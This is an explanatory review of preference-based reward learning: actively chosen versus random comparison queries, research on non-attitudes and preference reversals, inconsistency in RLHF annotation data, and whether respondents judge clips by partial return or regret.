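The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method produced them. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant in both simulations.

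At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants watched one movement based on each learned reward function. They preferred the movement based on the reward learned through information gain (p < 0.05). This is encouraging, because easy questions are of little use if they lead to the wrong behaviour. But the study was small, and participants compared information gain only with volume removal, not with random questions. They had also ranked the features in plain language beforehand to help them answer consistently, so the results may not carry over to people whose preferences are unstable.

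### Demonstrations first, questions second

A demonstration contains more information than a comparison but is often imprecise. DemPref, a method from Bıyık and colleagues, starts with demonstrations and then uses questions to refine what it learned from them. The learner sets β low for the demonstrations, typically at 0.02, so that a clumsy demonstration doesn't make it too confident.

They prove that, when the learner chooses questions by information gain, starting with demonstrations provides at least as much information as starting with questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the learner can choose better questions after seeing one. The proof assumes that people demonstrate according to the Boltzmann model. In simulations, the order made a small but consistent difference.

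Having a demonstration at all made a larger difference. With one demonstration, the learner did as well after 10 questions as it did without any after 30 in a driving task, 35 in a simulated Moon landing and 20 in a task with the Fetch arm. These tests used volume removal, and a program produced the demonstrations by planning for the simulated person's true reward. For the Fetch arm, three demonstrations were worse than one, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well. Several poor demonstrations can lead the learner to assign high probability to the wrong reward function, and it then needs extra questions to recover.

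In a study with 15 people and a physical Fetch robot, one system learned by IRL from five demonstrations, and the other learned from one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants had to steer the arm towards a goal with a keyboard, keeping it low and avoiding an obstacle. Many struggled, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot." The robots trained by IRL often didn't try to reach the goal. They had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the arm in one of the test scenes than in training.

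Participants thought the robot that had also asked questions did the task better, and they preferred its training method (both p < 0.05), but they did not rate it as easier to use. Several complained about the wait of roughly 45 seconds while the computer generated each question, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out. The study chose its questions by volume removal, and choosing them by information gain might have helped with the last problem.

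### Asking only about what matters

Reducing uncertainty about the reward function is useful only if it improves what the robot does. Suppose the coffee robot works in a kitchen with no laptop. Information gain may still lead it to ask how far it should stay from laptops, because that weight is as uncertain as the others. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) criticise information gain for treating all parameters of the reward function as equally important, even though many different settings produce the same behaviour.

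Alternatively, the learner can find two plausible reward functions for which acting on the wrong one would lose the most reward. It then shows the respondent the best trajectory for each and asks them to choose. Ellis and colleagues report that this "maximum regret" approach can find the best trajectory faster than choosing questions by information gain. But the learner must be able to compute the best trajectory for any reward function, which may be impractical for a complicated robot.

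Their own method lets the designer say what counts as getting the reward right, for example ranking trajectories in the correct order. The learner then asks the question that should leave the remaining candidate reward functions most alike by this standard. If all the candidates produce the same ranking, the learner has nothing left to ask, even if their weights differ. The method outperformed information gain by up to 85% at learning reward functions that still worked in a new setting. The tests covered an artificial task, a simulated assistive robot and text.

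Medical researchers have used a similar idea to combine several outcomes of a treatment into one judgement of its benefit. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of outcome sets. The learner chooses each comparison for what it should reveal about the treatment's average effect in the patients of interest, rather than trying to learn every detail of the clinicians' preferences. It stops after a fixed number of questions, based on how much time the clinicians have.

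### How many questions it takes

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study a case where every question demands a lot of the person. Someone using an assistive device, such as an exoskeleton, has to try each new setting before comparing it with the last one. The effects of a setting on that person aren't known in advance, so the learner must learn both those effects and how much the person values them.

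A September 2026 simulation compared three ways of choosing the next setting to try for 30 simulated users, whose wishes depended on eight outcomes. To predict which of two options a user would prefer with no more than 10% errors, the learner needed 958 queries when it chose settings at random, 563 when it used information gain, and 413 when it used a new method called boundary lookahead. Boundary lookahead identifies settings for which the user's preference is still in doubt and picks a trial that should reduce the uncertainty across all of them. It may try a setting mainly to learn how that setting affects the user, because this helps the learner choose better questions later.

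If each query took two minutes, the new method would save 18.2 hours compared with choosing queries at random, but 413 queries would still take almost 14 hours. Much of that time goes into distinguishing options that the user values almost equally. On a moderately difficult test that left out the closest pairs, boundary lookahead reached the same error rate after about 50 queries.

Choosing queries by information gain was less reliable. It needed more queries than random choice at the largest number of outcomes tested, and it also did worse than random choice on the easiest pairs. Park and Collins suggest that it can favor regions where the candidate reward functions differ only because each is extrapolated from very little data. Under the new method, leaving out an outcome that mattered to the user sharply increased errors, whereas including irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. No real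 user has tested the system yet.

Information gain is also hard to calculate when a neural network represents the reward function, because the learner needs a belief about all of the network's adjustable numbers, and there may be thousands. A common workaround is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In a study from the same month, Zhou and Biyik instead track a belief about just 200 numbers, which together determine how the whole network changes. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, their method was about five times faster than training several networks and predicted preferences better.

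Choosing the questions contributed little to this result, since Zhou and Biyik's method did about as well with random ones (the small difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.077). For the group of separately trained networks, though, chosen questions were clearly better than random ones. A formula generated the answers in these tests. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd workers instead, none of the five methods they compared predicted those answers well. They attribute this to differences in the workers' preferences.

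*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested whether choosing which pairs of language model outputs to compare gives a consistent advantage over the same number of random pairs, and concluded that random pairs are hard to beat. The model being trained already produces varied and relevant outputs, so choosing among them may add less. Choosing questions is most attractive when each answer is hard to get and most of the possible questions would be uninformative.

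### Easy according to the choice model

Information gain favours easy questions only if the assumed choice model makes errors more likely on hard ones. Under the formula used so far, people make more mistakes when two options are close. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) uses a simpler model in which the error rate doesn't depend on how similar the options are. If the coffee robot assumed that people pick the path they prefer 88% of the time, whatever the gap, it would value the question with the 0.2-metre gap at 0.47 bits, the same as the one with the 2-metre gap.

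Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the respondent, and suggest fitting the model to each user. This would help if someone is more careful or careless than average, but it wouldn't be enough if they care about something the model leaves out. Merker and colleagues go further and assume, before asking each question, which features the respondent will pay attention to. A well-designed pair of trajectories may make the respondent more likely to notice those features, but the robot can't see what the person is looking at.

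A learner with a wrong model of a person may misinterpret the answers, and it also uses that model to choose its questions. Random questions avoid the second problem because they don't depend on the model. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) tested the effect of a wrong model by simulating people whose judgements didn't fit the learner's assumptions. When the mismatch was small, questions the learner chose could still beat random ones. As the mismatch grew, their advantage shrank, and in some cases they did no better than random questions, or did worse.

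The coffee robot assumes that the respondent wants it either to keep away or to come close. For someone who doesn't care about the distance, the question that the robot rates as easy has no right answer, but they still have to pick a path. They choose one at random, and the robot becomes 88% confident in a preference they don't have.

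## The case that many answers are not settled preferences

When a respondent picks path A, the learner treats the answer as evidence of a preference that existed before the question. A long line of work in psychology and political science suggests that often there was none. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* opens with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The two-option formula assumes that respondents are like the first umpire and report a definite preference with some error. Slovic thinks people facing important, complex or unfamiliar options are more like the third. They give a constructed preference, which they put together from whatever the question brings to mind as they answer. Other researchers describe non-attitudes, which are answers from people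 who have no view on the matter.

### Answers from people with no view

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

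*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate, explains why Converse rejected the idea that people had changed their minds. The totals on each side barely moved, so people switching in one direction would have had to balance those switching in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should accumulate.

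Converse proposed instead that some people have a fixed view and always repeat it, while the rest have no view and in effect toss a coin each time. Suppose 30% of people have a fixed view. They all give the same answer twice, and so do half of the other 70%, by chance, which makes 65%, or 13 in 20. The model can be tested, because anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be a coin-tosser, so their second answer should not help predict their third. On a question about power and housing, the model fitted almost perfectly. On the other questions it came close, but left some room for real changes of opinion.

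According to Smith, Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded instead that people had stable views which the questions measured badly. If he is right, a learner can average out the errors by asking more questions. That will not work if people have no view, because there is no preference to estimate.

Smith argues that people fall along a continuum from having firm views to having none, and that Converse's division into two groups obscures this. But he also cites evidence that surveys record many opinions that people don't hold. When interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one study, between 14% and 47% of those who couldn't define a term in the question gave an opinion anyway.

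A comparison query usually has no "don't know" option. Some learners accept "about equal", but that answer doesn't describe someone with no view, because it means the person has weighed the two options and found them about equally good.

### One person, two rankings

If a preference exists before anyone asks about it, different ways of asking should produce the same ranking. Slovic calls this principle procedure invariance. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested it with pairs of bets like this one:

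- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets pay almost the same on average. The safe bet pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

In the experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of several pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. On average, they priced the safe bets 7 cents below what the bets were worth and the long shots $3.56 above. Someone who made exactly these errors would ask $3.88 for the safe bet above and $7.50 for the long shot, even if they had chosen to play the safe bet. Psychologists call this contradiction between choice and price a preference reversal. 127 students (73%) reversed every time they chose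 a safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the risk. A $4 win needs little adjustment, but a $16 win needs a lot, and people stop too soon, so they price that bet too high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the chance of winning matters more.

Carelessness can't explain the result. Even in the version of that explanation that best fits the data, people would make the opposite contradiction (choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet) just as often. It occurred in 3% of cases, against 42.5% for the predicted one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with a student who had faced a similar pair three times. He chose the safe bet every time, yet he always valued the long shot more highly, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 each time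 for the safe bet.

He took part in a smaller experiment with 14 students, who received careful instructions and played the bets for money. Eleven of them reversed at least once, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only when the experimenter explained how she could exploit them. With the prices above, she could sell a student the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the safe bet they liked better, buy the safe bet back for $3.88, and start again, having made $3.62. The last two refused to change their answers and insisted that they reflected how they felt.

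Economists found this hard to believe. Slovic recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding, with 13 possible objections in mind, but the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can arrive at a single ranking with enough practice, but they may not have had one when they started, and few people who answer a robot's questions will have had such practice.

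A learner that only asks for choices would never see a reversal, but its results would still depend on how it asked. Slovic describes a study in which people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. A learner that relied on choices would therefore infer a much greater willingness to pay for lives than one that asked people to fill in figures. Slovic does not treat the choice as the true preference and the other answer as the biased one. People who choose tend to go by the most important attribute, which is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to justify. Such justifications are weak evidence of a settled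 preference, since people in choice blindness experiments defend options they didn't pick.

Slovic's advice is to accept that asking helps to create the answer, and to ask well. He quotes an earlier paper he co-wrote on surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. It recommends that survey designers work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

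### Four kinds of answer in RLHF data

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to the ratings companies use to train language models. They argue that researchers have spent years studying how to combine people's answers but very little time studying whether those answers are preferences. They distinguish four kinds of answers.

| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | What to do with it |
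|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator assembles a preference from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task is faulty, or the annotator misread it | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Train on it |

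To tell these apart, they propose checking whether people give the same answer when an item is repeated, reworded without changing its meaning, or shown with its options in a different order, and whether their answers are consistent across items that involve the same value. These checks would not detect that two annotators consistently understand "helpful" in different ways.

Few datasets contain the repeated items that such checks need. Ghafouri and colleagues found two suitable ones: PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When they compared pairs of similar items rated by the same person, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

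In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

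All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the percentages don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences also depends on the researchers' judgement of the content. They call an answer a non-attitude if they see no basis for a preference, as with a greeting, and constructed if they see several reasonable ways to judge the content. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from the definition.

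PluriHarms allows a more direct test of wording because it contains three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors don't mostly cancel out across annotators, as random errors would. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

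This shows that the verdicts depend heavily on whose answers count, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency check may favour strict annotators whether or not they have thought harder. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves the trained model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid it by recruiting different people.

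Defenders of the standard approach reply that a choice model already allows for inconsistency. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the two-option formula gives a reward gap of log(3), or about 1.1, which is a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to interpret a constructed preference, and that training on it can be defended. But they object that other people can produce the same numbers. An annotator who always picks A under one wording and always picks B under another will also end up at 75:25 if three quarters of the questions use the first wording. That split comes from the questionnaire, and the learner would infer a different preference from a different mix of wordings.

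### Asking the same question again

The simplest check is to repeat a question later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal details the chatbot remembered about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
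|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Not every mismatch is a reversal, because people who moved to "about the same" also count as disagreeing. With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the "much better" judgements.

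An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with the standard model, because a settled preference with ordinary slips could produce it. If someone picks their preferred answer 80% of the time, two judgements will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Researchers need many repeats and a range of easy and hard questions to find out whether a settled preference lies behind the slips.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, where they asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the information shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

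Three of the six pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain more years of life, could work more afterwards, had an elderly dependent and was less obese. On these pairs, people departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. The other three involved real trade-offs, such as a patient who would gain 20 years against one who would gain 10 but had waited longer and had someone to look after. On these, people departed from their usual choice 12–14% of the time. Someone who does so 14% of the time will, if asked twice, give different answers about 24% of the time, which is similar to the chatbot study's results. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any pair.

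The best predictor of inconsistent answers was how close the two patients scored on the person's own priorities, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated by fitting the two-option formula to all of that person's answers. Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, since on the three hard pairs people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. The amount of information doesn't seem to explain it either, since one of the easy pairs differed in as many respects as the hard ones.

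This supports the standard model to some extent, because the formula predicts stable answers when the gap is wide and unstable ones when it is narrow. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that asking once may be enough where people have clear preferences. But a learner can't work out from easy pairs alone how someone trades years of life against waiting time. It also needs answers to close calls, which are the answers that change most.

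People who pick different patients on different days in a close call may be indifferent between them, which would make their answers consistent. Boerstler and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation, but point out that the patients are not indifferent to the result.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the preferences themselves. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models predicted the same choice. Models of the same person on different days agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed 89% of the time, and the researchers take the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated person never made mistakes, so ordinary mistakes by real people may explain part of that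 difference.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found signs of a gradual shift. Participants gave a different answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time on average. Models fitted to two different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually got worse at predicting their choices as they answered more questions.

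Some participants relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or still working out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. Interviews suggest that the second sometimes is. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that some people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it aloud, two of them when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents should count.

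### What instability does to a learner that chooses its questions

Unstable answers are a problem for any learner, but more so for one that uses earlier answers to choose each question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* examined this with simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. One active learner chose questions by information gain, and another chose the comparison whose answer was most uncertain under its current estimate. A third learner asked random questions.

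In the first set of simulations, the weights each simulated person gave to the features changed once, after a certain number of questions. Some people went from caring about several features to only one, some went from one to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. Both active learners did better than the random one before the change. The results afterwards depended on how complicated the decision was and how late the change came.

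With five features, the learner that used information gain recovered well after preferences changed. When people narrowed their preferences to their most important feature after ten questions, it outperformed random questioning again within another ten. Even when they switched to entirely new weights, it did so within 20. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active learners often did no better than the random one for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

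The researchers attribute this to the active learners' dependence on earlier answers. After two answers in favour of the further path, for example, the coffee robot expects to learn little from a third question about distance, so it stops asking or moves on to another feature. If the person then changes their mind, nothing prompts the robot to ask about distance again, and it may not detect the change. The old answers also hold back a robot that asks at random, since it fits one set of weights to everything the person has said, but some of its questions will still be about distance.

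The learners assumed that people add up weighted features, but some simulated people instead followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age. With these people and many features, the learner using information gain still did slightly better than random questioning after 30 comparisons. With few features, both active learners did about as well as random questioning or worse. The active learners could still beat random questioning when people let a few features affect the weight of others, for instance by counting dependents for more if the patient was young.

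The last set of simulations compared two sources of inconsistency, noise in the answer and noise in the preference. In the first, people have fixed weights and work out how much better one option is, but a random error affects their answer. In the second, their weights vary around an average, and they answer each question using their weights at that moment.

Choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random when the noise was in the answers, even when there was a lot of it, but when the noise was in the preference, information gain did no better than random questioning at almost every noise level tested.

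The coffee robot example again suggests a reason. If the person has a fixed preference but sometimes answers wrongly, the robot can reduce these errors by offering paths that differ more, which is how information gain finds easy questions. Suppose instead that the person's weight on distance varies between questions, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. They pick the further path whenever the weight is above zero, which happens 62% of the time, whether the paths differ by 2 metres or 20 centimetres. No question about distance is easier than any other, so searching for an easier one doesn't help the robot.

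Active learning therefore works best with someone who knows what they want but makes mistakes when the options are close. The stable answers to easy kidney questions are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with someone whose weights vary only a little. Neither kind of noise explains preference reversals, because most of them go in the same direction.

Designers can allow for instability in answers if they know what kind to expect. When a respondent is still forming a view, the learner can ignore the first few answers or give recent ones more weight. This would throw away good evidence if the respondent already had a settled view and just made mistakes in answering.

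The learner can also test whether the person has a preference, but only if it considers the possibility that they don't. Suppose the coffee robot allows for three kinds of person: those who want distance, those who want it close, and those who have no view and pick at random. It starts with a probability of one third for each and asks about two paths that differ by 2 metres. If the person picks the further path, "wants distance" rises to 59% and "wants it close" falls to 8%, but "no view" stays at 33%, so a single answer gives no evidence about whether the person has a view.

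Asking the same question again changes the probability that the person has no view. If they pick the other path the second time, it rises to 54%. If they pick the same one, it falls to 24%, and after five matching answers it is down to 6%. Repeating the question would expose the annotator who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, but not the student with the two bets, who gave the same answer every time until someone asked him in a different way.

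## Does the respondent understand the question?

Even someone with a settled preference can mislead a learner by answering a different question from the one its designers intended. They may not know what the options are, or they may judge them by features the query isn't about. They may also consider the right features but compare the options by a different standard. For example, they may choose the driver who made better decisions, while the learner treats their answer as a comparison of points scored.

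### Options that people don't know or don't see

People often answer questions they can't have understood. In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) asked 600 Americans whether they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", a word the researchers had made up, and 11.9% said yes. In the same survey, 12.2% claimed they could name from memory every senator who has ever served, and 5.8% reported having had a fatal heart attack. Litman and colleagues blame inattention, mischief and a habit of saying yes. Someone choosing between A and B can't just say yes, so we can't infer from the 11.9% how many people would answer a robot's question without understanding it.

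Careful respondents misread questions too. When Litman and colleagues asked people to describe what they had done, one person who had reported using "household cleaner" on their skin had washed their hands with antibacterial soap. Another, who had reported misting their body with alcohol, had sprayed their clothes. In a second survey of 688 people, only one still claimed, after several checks, to have swallowed a cleaning product on purpose, and that person also gave their weight as 1,900 pounds. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells a tool for screening out careless respondents, so they have an interest in finding them, but readers can see from the soap answer itself that the respondent misunderstood the question.

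In a comparison query, the options are usually on the screen, but people may still miss something important about them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared how lay people and trained experts judged chatbots' emotional support. When the raters looked for endorsement, which included moral approval, the majority of lay raters caught only 60% of the cases that both experts had marked. Someone who prefers the warmer of two replies may not notice that it also approves of something they did. A reward function fitted to such choices could reward that approval even though people didn't knowingly choose it.

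Teaching people about the options beforehand doesn't always work either. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) explained a simple driving game to people online, let them practise, and then gave them a short quiz on, for instance, what happens when the van hits a sheep. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who did badly on the quiz, or who preferred a path that ended in such a crash to one that didn't. This removed 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another.

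### Looking at something else

Suppose the coffee robot shows someone two paths. Path A stays 2.5 metres away from them but tilts the cup a little. Path B passes at half a metre and keeps the cup level. The level cup is already known to be worth 1 to this person, and the query is meant to reveal whether their weight on distance is +1 per metre (keep away) or −1 per metre (come close). If they want distance, A beats B by 2 − 1 = 1, and they should pick B only 27% of the time. If they want the robot close, B beats A by 2 + 1 = 3, and they should pick B 95% of the time. They pick B, and the probability the robot assigns to their wanting distance falls from 50% to 22%.

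But this person was only watching the cup. They would have been equally likely to pick B whatever they felt about distance, so the belief should have stayed at 50%.

One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a feature query, which asks which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. Their choice model gives a feature a higher chance of being the answer if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the two paths:

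P(feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × size of the difference in f)

Ten students taught a simulated car to drive, once with 20 ordinary comparisons and once with 20 that included feature queries. In test scenes, they chose the behaviour learned with feature queries 74% of the time. In a pilot study, adding feature queries also seemed to make the comparisons more reliable. The estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, so for a reward gap of 1, people would pick the better path more than 99% of the time instead of 83%. Basu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may simply have been easier, because their method favours pairs of paths that differ in only a few features.

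Students could also skip a feature query if they were unsure. In simulations, this option improved learning. But the researchers were surprised to find that the learner did much worse when it accounted for possible skips in choosing its questions.

Feature queries only work if people can understand the features, which rules out most features that neural networks learn automatically. People may also be wrong about their own reasons, as the choice blindness experiments suggest. The model also assumes that people name the feature that mattered most to them. If someone names the cup because they never noticed the distance, the robot will infer that they care little about distance.

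Merker and colleagues try to direct people's attention before they answer. They model attention with a separate β for each feature, so a β of zero for distance means the person ignored distance. The robot can't infer this β from the answers alone, because someone who doesn't notice the distance makes the same choices as someone who doesn't care about it.

An earlier method looks for neglected features in the person's demonstrations. If someone keeps the cup level every time but passes the laptop at widely varying distances, they probably weren't paying attention to the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who do or don't care about the feature. It also uses a language model to identify which features are likely to matter, so that it doesn't ask about the apple. The robot then names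 the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

In October 2026 the same team replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. Before asking anything, the robot edits what it has learned from the original demonstrations. It keeps its belief about features the person handled carefully, returns to complete uncertainty about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which favors pairs of paths that differ in the neglected features because almost all of its uncertainty is about them. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

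In simulations, the edited belief led to better behaviour than the standard method, which takes the demonstrations at face value. The average improvement was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at that person.

Telling people which features to consider helped less reliably. The simulated people ignored everything except the features the robot named. When it named only one, its performance improved at first and then declined. The robot could learn from the answers that the person cared about distance, but not how much of anything else they would give up for it, so it gave distance too much weight.

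Twelve real people then tried the system with and without each of the two changes. The researchers told them what to want, for example that the robot should stay away from the laptop, so that they could check the learned reward against a known answer. Each change improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for both), and the two together improved it more. The explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But participants didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no significant preference for any version. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

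The robot in this study also received a correct list of the neglected features. The results therefore show that directing questions and attention to the right features helps, but not that a robot can find those features in real people's demonstrations.

### Comparing by another standard

In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game, a van loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose a respondent watches two clips, each three moves long and starting five moves from the goal. In clip A, the van drives directly away from the goal and picks up a coin on its third move. In clip B, it drives straight towards the goal.

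| | Clip A: away, with a coin | Clip B: towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected in the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Most points still available afterwards | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |

Clip A has collected more points so far, but the van in clip B has made better decisions. Researchers call the sum of the rewards within a clip its partial return. Regret measures what the decisions in the clip have cost:

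regret = best score possible at the start − best score still possible after the clip

The best possible score at the start is 45, so A has a regret of 5 and B has a regret of 0. The two-option formula predicts that 73% of people will pick A if they go by partial return, and that more than 99% will pick B if they go by regret.

A learner that assumes the wrong standard can draw strange conclusions. The two clips differ in partial return only because of the coin. If the respondent picks B because it shows better driving, a learner that assumes partial return will infer that they dislike coins.

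When outcomes depend on luck, researchers instead calculate regret by adding up how much worse each decision would turn out, on average, than the best one available. Buying a lottery ticket can therefore have positive regret even if the ticket wins and the partial return is excellent.

According to *SP3O* (2026), most later work has followed Christiano and colleagues in assuming partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed regret instead in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash. In chess, where the reward comes only at the end, all clips of equal length from the middle of a game have the same partial return, however well the players move.

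Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in the driving game better than partial return did, and that the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. But using regret means assuming that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. This is reasonable for people watching a van on a small map, but much less so for a beginner watching two clips of a chess game.

People might also use standards between these two. In Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), the respondent judges a clip by the reward in it plus their own estimate of the reward to follow. That estimate may be wrong, so someone who mistakenly believes there is a shortcut just beyond the coin might pick A even though they care only about reaching the goal. *SP3O* suggests that people imagine how the same driver would continue, which doesn't require them to know the best way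 to drive.

These distinctions matter less for most current RLHF on language models, where people compare single responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect them to matter more when companies train models on longer sequences of decisions.

### Teaching people which standard to use

Researchers can try to find out which standard people use, or they can ask people to use a particular one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing the latter. Everyone learned the game's rewards beforehand, and each experiment included a control group that received no guidance on which standard to use.

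| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people to use one of them | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people, then tested them on a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

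Showing participants the numbers was effective, even without instructions to use them. But this isn't a practical solution, because a designer who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward function.

Training people is more practical. Participants learned to calculate partial return or regret, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of clips. Those trained on partial return were told to ignore what the van might score later. Their answers fitted partial return better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of partial return. Adding 2 points to every move wouldn't change any comparison between two three-move clips, but each move would then earn a point instead of costing one, so the van would do best to drive around forever. Only comparisons between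 clips of different lengths can rule out such a reward function, and most of the clips in the experiment had the same length.

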